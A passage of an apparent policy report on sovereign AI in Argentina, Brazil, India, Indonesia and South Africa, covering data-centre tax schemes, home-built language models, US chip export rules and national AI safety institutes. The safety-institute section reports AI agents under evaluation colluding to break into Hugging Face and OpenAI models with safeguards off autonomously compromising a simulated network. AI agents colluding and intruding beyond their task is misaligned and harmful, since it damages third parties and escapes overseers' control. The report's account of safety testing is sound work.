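|---|---|
| Land | Sur Energy had named three possible provinces but no site |
| Electricity | Sur Energy had preliminary arrangements with two power companies |
| Builder | Sur Energy was to form a consortium with a cloud infrastructure developer, which it had not named |
| Money | Kargieman expected it from investment funds, not OpenAI |
| Customer | OpenAI had signed a letter of intent |
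| Tax terms | Sur Energy had not applied for them |

That is the latest clear status of the project, which was well behind Kargieman's timetable. It may not have been abandoned, since OpenAI representatives were among the technology figures who met Milei or his aides in the months before November.

### RIGI and the "Super RIGI" bill

RIGI, Argentina's incentive scheme for large investments, taxes the profits of approved projects at 25%, against a normal top rate of 35%. It also promises 30 years of stable rules and lets investors take disputes with the state to international arbitration. Argentina has defaulted on its debts and restricted access to dollars many times, so these promises may be worth more to investors than the tax cut.

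Investors have proposed mainly mining and energy projects. Rodríguez (2026), in *De Vaca muerta a los data centers*, reports that the economy minister, Luis Caputo, said on 2 December that the government had approved 32 projects worth $132 billion and that companies had spent $9.1 billion. That is 7% of the total, which is not alarming for projects that can last decades.

In May 2026 Milei's government sent Congress a more generous version for industries that barely exist in Argentina, including AI and semiconductors. IntelliNews' *Argentina unveils ‘Super RIGI’ bill to attract billion-dollar technology investments* (2026) sets out the main terms:

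- Projects must be worth at least $1 billion, and companies must invest 20% of what they pledge within two years.
- The income tax rate falls to 15%.
- Imports and exports connected with the project are free of customs duties.
- Companies can gradually keep more of the foreign currency they earn from exports, reaching 100% in the third year.
- The promises of stable rules and arbitration continue.

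The lower house passed the bill on 24 June by 130 votes to 106, with seven abstentions (Cámara de Diputados, 2026, *Diputados le dio media sanción al “Súper RIGI”*). Mario Manrique, an opposition deputy, argued that it conflicted with at least ten articles of the constitution.

The government needed the support of Senate allies who wanted changes. M24Digital's *Súper RIGI* (2026) reports that provincial governors asked for large data centres to generate their own electricity, so that they would not take supply from homes and businesses. The government accepted a weaker condition, under which data centres would need their own substations, according to M24Digital's *Super-RIGI* (2026). Substations connect a site to the grid and change the voltage, but they don't produce power. Requiring them could spare other customers some of the cost of the connection but wouldn't help in a shortage.

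Even with these concessions, the government lacked the signatures to get the bill out of committee on 3 September, and it missed its target of a full Senate vote on 10 September. The Senate did pass an investment scheme on 29 October, by 60 votes to 2, but this was a separate one for projects of $12 million or more (La Prensa, *Media sanción de la Cámara Alta al nuevo régimen de incentivos fiscales*, 2026). The Super RIGI was still waiting in November. Milei's government then put it on the agenda for special sessions from 1 to 31 December, alongside ten other bills (Lesta and Matera, *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más*, 2026). As of 2 December 2026, it was not law. If the Senate passes the amended text, the lower house will have to vote again (Lucero Torres, *El oficialismo acepta cambios al Súper RIGI para obtener el dictamen*, 2026).

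Kargieman said Stargate Argentina would be impossible without RIGI. RIGI was already in place, but Sur Energy still hadn't applied seven months after the announcement. Low taxes were evidently not enough, and after a further tax cut to 15%, the project would still need a lender and a customer with a binding contract.

### Can local people use the machines?

A data centre's location matters less than politicians tend to suggest. A company in Buenos Aires can already rent computing power in Texas, and the extra fraction of a second hardly matters to someone waiting for a chatbot's long answer. Location matters more when the law requires medical or tax records to stay in the country. Even then, American courts can order American cloud companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

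Local users can use a foreign data centre if the operator will sell them computing time at a price they can afford. Milei's bill does not require operators to do this. Alan Rocha Varsanyi, a researcher at the Argentine environmental group Observatorio Petrolero Sur, told ABC News that the computing capacity would go wherever OpenAI or other companies needed it.

Government control is even harder to get. A government can cut off a data centre's electricity or withdraw its permits, but neither step lets officials use the computers. The foreign operator can lock its systems remotely, and the host would struggle to get spare parts. Most foreign-owned data centres don't meet the definition of sovereign AI as something a state controls or can keep using after foreign suppliers leave.

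Brazil has tried to secure some access to the capacity of data centres it hosts. In September 2025 its government created Redata, a programme that suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment. In return, companies had to offer at least 10% of their capacity to the domestic market, invest in Brazilian research, use clean electricity and meet a strict limit on water use. On a 500-megawatt site, 10% would be 50 megawatts, about 16 times the power available to Brazil's planned public supercomputer. Customers would still pay commercial prices, so a university might not be able to afford much capacity.

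Redata began as a temporary presidential measure. It lapsed in February 2026, after the lower house passed a replacement bill but before the Senate voted on it. Brazil also offers tax breaks in export zones, and TikTok chose a zone in the north-eastern state of Ceará for a very large data centre. The zone's incentives are for selling services abroad, which is nearly the opposite of reserving capacity for Brazilians.

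### India, Indonesia and South Africa

India's February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on what they earn from customers abroad using data centres in India. They have to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which pays tax as usual. The Indian company that runs the data centre also pays tax. If it belongs to the same group as the cloud company, it can declare a profit equal to 15% of its costs, and the tax office will accept that figure. On yearly costs of $100 million, it would have a taxable profit of $15 million and pay roughly $4 million in tax.

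This may cost India little revenue, because a cloud company that stayed in Singapore would have paid no Indian tax on its foreign sales. Argentina's bill instead lowers the tax on the local project company, which is the part of the business that the state can most easily tax.

Much of the $250 billion pledged around India's summit comes from Indian companies. Two conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, promised about $110 billion over seven years and $100 billion by 2035, respectively. If the total counts both pledges in full, they make up more than four-fifths of it. Some of their data centres will serve foreign tenants. Adani, for example, is a partner in Google's planned $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. Indian ownership keeps more of the profit in the country, though the chips and the largest customers may still be American. The pledges run for up to a decade, so it is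 too early to say how many the companies will keep.

Indonesia has about seven times the population of Malaysia and Singapore combined but less data-centre capacity than either. Singapore became the region's hub because of its cable connections and predictable rules. When it paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022 to save land and power, developers went to nearby Johor, in Malaysia, where land and power were available. The Indonesian island of Batam is also a short ferry ride from Singapore, but it attracted large projects later than Johor did. Nvidia's halt to chip shipments in November 2026 makes it harder for Indonesia to catch up.

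South Africa's new commercial centres are smaller and more useful to local customers. Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company, announced in 2025 that it would install about 3,000 Nvidia GPUs there and rent them to African businesses and researchers. South Africa's main public supercomputer has a few dozen GPUs. Microsoft, which already had data centres in the country, promised to spend another 5.4 billion rand (about $300 million) by the end of 2027.

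### Jobs and revenue

Data centres need far more workers during construction than in operation. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other American state, the legislature's audit commission found in 2024 that a typical building needed up to about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction and about 50 afterwards. Kargieman forecast a similar pattern for Stargate Argentina, with thousands of construction workers and then around 100 staff. An investment of $25 billion would amount to $250 million for each permanent job. Kargieman said direct employment was not the reason to build the project.

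Tax revenue could be larger, but it would arrive late. El Litoral's *El Senado busca el dictamen del super-Rigi* (2026) reports that companies under the Super RIGI could deduct 60% of their investment from taxable profit in the first year and 20% in each of the next two, and could carry losses forward without limit. A $25 billion centre that earned $5 billion a year before these deductions would pay no income tax for five years. If it then replaced its servers every five years for $15 billion and could deduct that too, its taxable profit would average $2 billion a year.

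| Yearly income for Argentina | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wages of 100 staff at $40,000 each | $4 million |
| Electricity sales at $60 per megawatt-hour | $260 million |
| Income tax, first five years | Nothing |
| Average income tax later, at 15% | $300 million |
| Average income tax later, at RIGI's 25% | $500 million |

The example is generous to Argentina because it assumes that the project company owns the chips and books all the profit there. If OpenAI or a cloud company owned the chips, the Argentine company might only collect rent for the building, and its taxable profit would be much smaller.

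Caputo says 82% of the money spent under RIGI so far has gone on local purchases. Data centres can't match that because imported servers make up most of their cost. The bill sets a 20% minimum for local purchasing, and some of the government's allies want only goods made in Argentina to count towards it. Developers could meet the minimum as written by hiring local builders, but the stricter version would constrain them.

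### Electricity and water

A 500-megawatt centre running all year would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours of electricity, around 3% of Argentina's current consumption. Argentina could manage one such site, and for a country with abundant gas and wind, hosting is a new way to export energy. Several sites would be harder to supply. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, according to its statistics office, and by then the grid operator had largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin.

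Households can lose out if they help to pay for new power lines or if demand grows faster than supply. South Africa has an obvious reason to worry after years of rolling blackouts. Teraco, its largest data-centre operator, responded by commissioning its own 120-megawatt solar farm.

A data centre's water use depends mostly on its cooling system. Redata's limit was 0.05 litres per kilowatt-hour, which would allow a 500-megawatt centre about 220 million litres a year. A design that evaporates a litre per kilowatt-hour would need 20 times as much. Virginia's auditors found that most data centres used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. In late 2025, Johor stopped approving the designs that use the most water. Kargieman promised a closed cooling circuit for Stargate Argentina, but the Super RIGI wouldn't require companies to disclose their water or energy use,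 so outsiders would have trouble checking whether the promise was kept. iProfesional's *Regimen para data centers en Argentina genero polémica y preocupa a ambientalistas* (2026) reports that the scheme's priority access to strategic resources has also drawn criticism.

### Who has the stronger hand?

Before construction, the company has the advantage because it can take the project to Brazil or Chile instead. Once the company has sunk billions into a site, the host could normally ask for more. Under the Super RIGI, Argentina would give up much of that power by promising 30 years of stable tax, customs, currency and social-security rules, and arbitration would make the promise expensive to break. Argentina could perhaps still add a water-reporting rule, because the promise does not obviously cover environmental law.

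The company also regains some of its bargaining power whenever its chips wear out. Unlike the owner of a copper mine, a data-centre operator can put its next $15 billion of servers in another country, leaving behind a building and a large electricity connection. A government can therefore most easily get what it wants in return for hosting, from computing time for universities to safety conditions, before it grants the tax break. Argentina's Senate still had that chance in December 2026, but its negotiations had so far been about substations and local suppliers.

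## How far do home-built models reduce dependence on foreign AI?

Much of the appeal of sovereign AI is that a government may be able to control a model even if it can't control the data centres on its soil. A trained model is a file, so the government can copy it and keep it.

### Three ways to get a model

Training a model from scratch costs the most. India's Press Information Bureau puts state support for the start-up Sarvam AI at ₹246.72 crore (about $27 million) in money and computing. Training also requires people who can clean trillions of words of text, design the model, keep thousands of chips working together and refine the result. The finished model usually performs well below frontier models. A foreign government can block the sale of more chips, but it can't remove the model from the machines that hold it.

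Adapting an open-weight model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model led by Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, had a budget of about $550,000 and started from Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta had already trained. This route needs good local data, but a smaller team and much less computing. The result can be about as good as the starting model, and better in the local language. The foreign developer can cut off only future versions, but Llama 3.1 was already a year and a half old when Latam-GPT came out in February 2026.

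Buying access to a frontier model gives the best quality and requires only ordinary software developers. Roodman and Bye gave an example price of 0.04 cents per answer to a PhD-level science question. At that rate, the money India committed to Sarvam would buy more than 65 billion answers, or about 46 for every person in India. Processing long documents or using the best models costs much more.

The supplier can also end the service within a day. In July 2025, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. Although these weren't AI services, a supplier can cut off online access to an AI model just as easily.

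### What India's teams have built

The IndiaAI Mission received more than 500 proposals and selected 12 teams in its first two rounds. PIB lists them as Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Gnani AI, Gan AI, Avaatar AI, BharatGen, Zenteiq, Gen Loop, Intellihealth, Shodh AI, Fractal Analytics and Tech Mahindra Maker's Lab. Some work on things other than chatbots, such as speech (Gnani) and materials discovery (Shodh).

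Sarvam has the clearest results. In early 2026 it released two open-weight models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company trained both from scratch in India on computers provided under the mission. The larger model has 106 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion for each token. This design, known as mixture of experts, makes a model cheaper to run.

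Sarvam AI trained its larger model, Sarvam-105B, on 12 trillion tokens, according to the model's documentation. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly 700 times fewer than Grok 4. Sarvam's 4,096 Nvidia H100s could in principle have finished this training in under a week, although the company's allocation was for six months. Experiments, failed runs, the smaller model and later refinement probably took much of the remaining time.

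Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines many tests into a single score for each model. Its *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave these results in April.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | United States | 33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | France | 27 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | 23 |
| INTELLECT-3 | United States | 22 |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 18 |
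| Sarvam 30B | India | 12 |
| Sarvam M, an earlier model adapted from a French one | India | 8 |

The best closed American models scored above 50 at the time, and labs have since released stronger ones. Sarvam 105B beat GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 on some tasks that require a model to act over several steps, but it completed only 1.5% of a set of hard programming tasks, against 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. Both Sarvam models tended to guess when they didn't know an answer, which is a serious weakness in a model meant for public services.

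OpenAI says gpt-oss-120B, the strongest of the four foreign rivals, uses about five billion parameters per token, half as many as Sarvam's model. This contradicts Artificial Analysis's claim that all four rivals use more than Sarvam's, which would partly explain why Sarvam's model trails them.

The company's own results are more favorable. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* model page reports 98.6% on a mathematics test, compared with 97.0% for gpt-oss-120B, and nearly equal scores in programming. Both sets of results can be accurate, because the mathematics test is too easy to separate good models and developers choose which tests to publish. Sarvam has since replaced its larger model's weights, so the April scores may understate the current version's performance.

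None of these figures measures performance in Indian languages, which was Sarvam's main purpose. Nvidia describes the models' accuracy in those languages as "leading", but it supplied the chips, so its assessment is not independent.

BharatGen, a group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has received a much larger award of ₹988.6 crore, about $106 million. In February 2026 it released Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model covering 22 Indian languages. Together, the awards to BharatGen and Sarvam are three times the cash the whole mission had received by then. Most of the support must therefore have been computing time not yet used or bills not yet due.

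There is little evidence of actual use. Sarvam says both its models are in production but does not say how many people use them. Bhashini, the government's translation and speech platform, had 1.2 million downloads and more than 450 active customers by February 2026, according to PIB. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India.

### Models in the other four countries

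Brazil's best-known public project is SoberanIA, a Portuguese language model that began in the north-eastern state of Piauí. Lambauer (2025) says in *Soberana AI* that its developers trained it on machines in Brazil, using a curated collection of texts called Jabuticaba. Its intended uses include answering citizens' questions, managing schools and monitoring the environment. There is little public evidence of how well it works or how many people use it. Lambauer, a Brazilian lawyer who broadly favours such models, warns that they need large amounts of high-quality national data, which Brazil has yet to assemble.

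The Rio computing centre planned with Huawei and iFlytek is due to produce the federal government's national model. InfoMoney's *Brasil terá supercomputador entre os 10 maiores do mundo* (2026) describes a partnership with China to develop new AI models. Brazil would own the result but rely heavily on Chinese engineers and chips to produce it.

Private companies lead in Indonesia. The telecoms firm Indosat and the technology group GoTo built Sahabat-AI, a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters, by adapting American open-weight models to Indonesian and regional languages such as Javanese and Sundanese. They offer it to the public as a chat service. The main test of the models' Indonesian comes from AI Singapore, a government programme that also helped develop the models, so the results are not fully independent.

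South Africa's best-known language model, InkubaLM, has about 0.4 billion parameters. Lelapa AI, a Johannesburg start-up with private investors, trained it from scratch for five African languages, including isiZulu and isiXhosa. Developers can use it as a component for tasks such as translation, but it is far too small to replace a general assistant.

Argentina has no state-backed national model of comparable size. Argentine and Brazilian institutions contributed to Latam-GPT, a 70-billion-parameter model funded mainly by CENIA and the regional development bank CAF.

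### Which American rules bind these countries?

For years, American export controls covered the sale of chips but not their rental, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could rent time on them in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's client note, traces the exclusion of rentals to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls.

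A new rule closed much of that gap on 19 November 2026. Anyone shipping chips to a data centre now needs an American licence if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide, including in all five countries, and also covers chips whose use changes after delivery.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS calculates a chip's units by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. Those already above the threshold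 have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule is stricter for Brazil and Indonesia. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to almost any customer there, and owners need one to transfer chips within either country. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand face the same requirement. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) notes that the rule covers chips American companies design even if the chips are made abroad, as they usually are.

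Buyers are exempt from the US restrictions on chip sales to Brazil if they or their ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian rival can. Brazilian public bodies aren't exempt either, so the government's planned supercomputer may need American permission, as Queiroz (2026) points out in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*.

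Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the US government's stated reason for the rule is a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will divert chips. Queiroz found that the rule names no Brazilian company and gives no evidence of diversion in Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely explanation is a data centre being built for TikTok at the port of Pecém, in Ceará. That is plausible, since TikTok's founding company, ByteDance, has its headquarters in Beijing.

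| American measure | Brazil and Indonesia | India, South Africa and Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for advanced chips, whoever the customer is | Binding, with an exemption for US-owned buyers | Does not apply |
| Licence for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies above the limit | Binding | Binding |
| Licence for chips bought by Chinese-owned companies | Binding | Binding |
| Chinese labs' loss of rented chips | Indirect: may slow the open-weight models they publish | Indirect, in the same way |

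These duties legally fall on companies that sell, ship or hold the chips, not on the governments. India, South Africa and Argentina currently have freer access than they would have had under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set limits for most of the world. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally repeals most of it. A country's position can change quickly, as Brazil had no special licence requirement until November. BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027.

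### American packages and Chinese offers

The US government also wants these countries to buy American AI. An executive order of July 2025 created a programme to promote "full-stack" export packages, in which a group of companies sells chips, cloud services, models, security and applications together. The packages are optional. One could save a ministry with few specialists a lot of work, but it would make changing suppliers harder because every layer would come from the same group. The exemption for US-owned buyers makes packages more attractive in Brazil and Indonesia, where one run by an American company could avoid the licence that a locally owned project needs.

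China competes mainly on price and openness. Folha's *IA chinesa avança no Brasil com preço da nuvem 40% menor* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud services in Brazil cost 40% less, that Tencent has launched an AI platform there and that Alibaba Cloud has announced its arrival. Fischer's *China quer ampliar IA aberta no BRICS* (2026) reports that China has also proposed an open AI community within BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. Argentina turned down an invitation to join BRICS in 2023.

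Chinese open-weight models may matter more than either. In August 2026, InfoMoney's *Ofensiva de IA da China cria 'zona da morte' para concorrentes* reported that five new Chinese models in eight weeks had narrowed the gap with American labs and put pressure on those labs' prices. Developers elsewhere increasingly start from Chinese models. AI Singapore, for instance, based a 2025 version of its South-East Asian model on Alibaba's Qwen, having previously used American models.

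Users of Chinese models can't inspect the training data, and political censorship or security weaknesses may remain after they adapt a model. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, reported in 2025 that AI agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI has an obvious interest in the comparison, so a middle-income country would benefit from repeating the test itself.

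Chinese hardware carries a legal risk too. Serpro, the Brazilian government's data-processing company, has finished testing Huawei equipment and is negotiating its installation, according to Machado da Costa (2026), in *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial*. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could breach US export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with US technology. Serpro might therefore avoid the licence requirement for Nvidia chips but face a dispute over Huawei's.

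### Is sovereign AI worth paying for?

Supporters of home-built models mainly cite language, security and bargaining power. Sceptics reply that a model trained on imported chips is not really independent, and that a country gains more by using good foreign models.

The language argument for home-built models is strongest for languages with few speakers online. In OpenAI's own 2025 tests of GPT-5 on translated exam questions, the model scored about 91% in Portuguese and Indonesian and 90% in Hindi, but 81% in Yoruba. Exam questions barely test slang, dialects or speech over a bad phone line, so local work can still be valuable in the larger languages. That work can be collecting data instead of building a new model. For example, a public collection of Javanese conversations could improve every model whose developer used it, including foreign ones.

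Lambauer's security argument is that a state can run a domestic model on its own machines, train it further on legal or medical records and avoid sending personal data abroad. An adapted foreign model offers the same advantages. Training from scratch also gives the state knowledge of what went into the model and a team that knows how to build another, but it is hard to say whether these benefits are worth $27 million, let alone $106 million.

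In *India's AI Middle Path Offers Lessons for Australia and New Zealand*, Atmakuri (2026) argues that countries should seek bargaining power rather than full self-sufficiency. A government with a workable alternative can refuse a system that doesn't meet its standards. Atmakuri wants countries to identify the critical sectors where they need local control and to fund a few shared datasets, models and tools as public goods.

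There is little sign so far that home-built models have changed what foreign suppliers offer, although the argument that they could is sound. OpenAI gave Indians a year's free use of a paid ChatGPT plan in November 2025, before Sarvam had released its large models, presumably because India is a huge market. In Brazil, cheap Chinese cloud services put more obvious pressure on American prices than SoberanIA does. Brazil's Chinese links may be why it is on the American licence list, in which case playing suppliers off against each other can also backfire.

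Sceptics are right that home-built models depend on foreign chips. Sarvam trained its "sovereign" models on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and India couldn't replace them with Indian ones. But home-built models still provide limited but real independence, because a model already running would survive a cut-off. In 8-bit form, Sarvam 105B takes up about 106 gigabytes, which fits on two Nvidia H100s. If American companies stopped all sales and services to India, offices that rely on ChatGPT would lose it at once, while Sarvam could run for years on machines already in the country. It would slowly fall behind newer models, and the chips would eventually fail.

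The technology site CIOL reports another doubt, about whether a model that anyone can download is sovereign. Publishing the weights gives up exclusive control, but the model remains sovereign in the sense that matters here, because India can still use it if a supplier leaves.

The sceptics' claim that adoption brings greater benefits is convincing for most everyday work. In April 2026 an Indian developer could download gpt-oss-120B for free and get a model that scored 15 points higher than Sarvam 105B, or pay for one that scored higher still. A hospital that waited for the national model would have been worse off. Adoption and building compete for little money in India, where support for Sarvam is only 2.4% of the mission's planned total, but they compete more for engineers.

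On this evidence, governments should buy frontier models for work that needs them and keep an adapted open-weight model ready for services that must keep running. Training from scratch is easier to justify for small models in neglected languages, or as a way to keep a skilled team together, than as a route to independence. A ministry can test its fallback by disconnecting the foreign service for a day and seeing what still works.

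## What can a safety institute do in a country without frontier labs?

A ministry that buys foreign models and keeps a home-built one in reserve needs to know how both behave. An AI safety institute's job is to find out. It is a public body that studies the risks of AI models, usually without power to regulate. These institutes test models before or after release, study incidents in which AI did harm or nearly did, write testing methods and advise governments. Britain opened one of the first in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute.

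### What each task requires

| Task | Staff | Compute | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a released model in local conditions | A few engineers, native speakers, specialists such as doctors | Very little, since the developer's servers run the model | A paid account |
| Test an open-weight model in depth | Machine-learning engineers | From one server to a small cluster | Downloaded weights |
| Test a frontier model for dangerous abilities | Scarce experts in cyberattacks, biology or AI itself | Often large | The developer's agreement |
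| Study incidents | Investigators and engineers | Little | Records from the companies involved |
| Write testing methods | Researchers and statisticians | Little to moderate | Public models are enough for most of it |
| Advise government | A few technically trained officials | None | Ministers who ask |

An institute might want to test whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Hindi as in English. If it wrote 1,000 requests and translated them into ten languages, it would have 10,000 answers to check. At about 1,000 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, the developer would charge $100 for them. Reading them at two minutes each would take one person 333 hours, or about eight weeks, and a second reader would double that. Nearly all the cost would be paying people who can write the requests and judge the answers in each language.

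The institute can't save much by using fewer requests. If the chatbot gives unsafe answers 5% of the time in English and 8% in Hindi, the gap is three percentage points. With 1,000 requests per language, the margin of error on the difference is about two points, so the gap probably isn't due to chance. With 100 requests per language, the margin is about seven points, which is too wide to rule out chance.

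A paid account lets testers study the finished product, including any filters around the model. If the product refuses to help with a cyberattack, they can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the filters blocked the answer. The developer may also close the account of a tester who keeps asking about explosives.

Open weights remove most of these obstacles. The institute can train an open-weight model to stop refusing requests and then measure what it can do, and others can repeat the test on an identical copy. The hardware is affordable, since even Sarvam's larger model fits on two H100s. But the results apply only to that model, and the strongest frontier models are closed.

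### What laboratory access adds

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, is a good example of a safety institute's work. A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practice attacks. This one imitated a well-protected company and had no deliberately planted way in. The institute ran the two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off, and both took over the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so.

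The attack was somewhat easier than a real one because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result was still serious enough that the institute said it supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the models' cyber abilities.

The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, which any of the five governments could pay. They would struggle to get the version without safeguards, which OpenAI does not sell to ordinary customers, and to find specialists who can build a realistic network and understand an original attack on it.

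Studying incidents depends on access too. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) describes an incident from the summer of 2026, in which about 1,200 AI agents under evaluation at a leading lab exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of them cooperated to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. The lab needed about two months and Hugging Face's own disclosure to get a full picture. An institute in Delhi or Brasília, with no right to the lab's records, would have had to wait for the public accounts. It could do much more to investigate a failure at a local hospital or bank, where its staff can at least ask for the files in person.

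### India's institute

India's government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI* reports that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has called it "a virtual network of institutions". According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the IndiaAI Mission incubates the institute on a "hub and spoke" model. The mission supplies the hub, and universities, research bodies and companies form the spokes. Each partner sets up a "cell", and the hub divides the work among the cells by expertise. IndiaAI invited applications from partners in May 2025.

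The official mandate of India's safety institute covers research on Indian tools and benchmarks, frameworks for AI governance, training, and preparing India for "next-generation AI systems". It does not mention testing foreign models before release.

The budget is tiny. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, puts the mission's whole "Safe & Trusted AI" component at ₹20.46 crore (about $2.2 million) over five years. That is 0.2% of the mission's planned total and a twelfth of the support promised to Sarvam. Employing ten engineers for those five years at ₹4 million (about $43,000) a year each would use almost all of it, leaving almost nothing for research grants. The British institute's annual budget is around £66 million, roughly 200 times as much per year.

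India's money has gone to research projects. The government chose the first eight before the institute existed, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) lists them:

- The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur studies machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data from a finished model.
- IIT Roorkee generates artificial data to reduce bias in datasets.
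- The National Institute of Technology Raipur works on bias in health care systems.
- The Defence Institute of Advanced Technology in Pune and the company Mindgraph work on explainable AI for security.
- IIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology Delhi (IIIT Delhi) work on protecting privacy in machine learning.
- IIIT Delhi also builds tools to assess whether a model is fair.
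- Civic Data Labs is building ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit that lets people outside a company take part in auditing its algorithms.
- Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a private university, is building Track-LLM, a framework for assessing the transparency and risks of language models.

A government telecoms engineering centre is a partner in three of these projects. A second round drew more than 400 proposals, and a committee picked five, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). The five include deepfake detection, an evaluation of gender bias and a tool that attacks language models to find their weaknesses.

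These are sensible subjects, and several of the tools could help an Indian hospital or bank check a system before using it. But official accounts from early 2026 describe themes, projects and plans, with no completed test of a named frontier model. Vaishnaw said that IIT Jodhpur's deepfake detection is now very accurate. That would be a real result if outsiders could check it on fakes made with newer software, where detectors tend to fail.

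Official accounts are also unclear about how far along the institute is. The Press Information Bureau's February 2026 summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines*, lists an AI Safety Institute among the new bodies that the guidelines recommend establishing. But it also recommends "adequate resources" for the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which was by then a year old.

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) would give the institute more to do. The drafting committee wanted it to develop draft standards and testing methods, advise regulators and work with bodies abroad. The full guidelines would also have it write guidance notes on how existing laws apply to AI and help turn incident reports into advice for sectors such as power and telecoms. These reports would come from a national database that draws on smaller local ones and lets organisations report failures without fear of a penalty. In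 February 2026 this database was still a medium-term goal.

In September 2026 Balaraman Ravindran, who led the committee, and Joshi praised India's guidelines but said the country still needed experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". The opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (Hindustan Times, 2026) appeared a few days later, 20 months after the government had announced such an institute.

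India's institute may also struggle to stay independent. *AI Governance in South Asia* (Mohanty, 2026) describes it as a body that supports the electronics ministry, which is responsible for both developing and regulating AI. The mission that houses the institute funds Sarvam's and BharatGen's models, so a critical test result would embarrass the mission. Britain's institute is part of a technology ministry too, but it mostly tests models the ministry didn't fund. India could reduce the conflict by committing to publish every evaluation of a state-backed model, whatever the result.

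### Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Argentina

Brazil's AI plan includes a National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI. A government table from April 2025 lists R$40 million (roughly $8 million) for the centre, all in grants from the science fund. That is more than three times what India has planned for AI safety, but only about 2% of the money for Brazil's supercomputer. The same part of the plan includes R$12 million for an AI observatory and R$500,000 for guides to responsible AI.

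The AI package President Lula presented at Macaíba in August 2026 included a structure for algorithmic transparency, according to Convergencia Latina's *Lula announces supercomputer installation in Rio Grande do Norte* (2026). This is probably the planned centre, or the start of it. It had presumably not begun testing by then, since the announcement was about setting it up. Judging by its name, the centre will concentrate on how automated systems reach decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit or a loan. Unless it interprets "trustworthy" broadly, Brazil would still need someone to examine dangerous abilities in frontier models.

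South Africa's withdrawn draft proposed five new institutions: an AI Safety Institute, a national AI commission, an ethics board, an ombudsperson and the insurance superfund (Acts Online, *Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy*, 2026). That would have been a lot for a department whose minister admitted that it lacked the capability to lead AI policy. The institute is the easiest to start early, because a body that only tests and advises doesn't need new legal powers. A university group with a modest grant could begin testing in isiZulu and Afrikaans while the department rewrites its draft.

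In September 2025, Indonesia's digital ministry was preparing two Presidential Regulations, one for its AI roadmap and one on safety and security in the use of AI, according to VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations* (2025). The article gave none of the second regulation's terms, so it is unclear whether the draft would create a testing body or only set duties for companies. Hammam Riza, the head of KORIKA, argued at the time against rushing into binding rules and sanctions.

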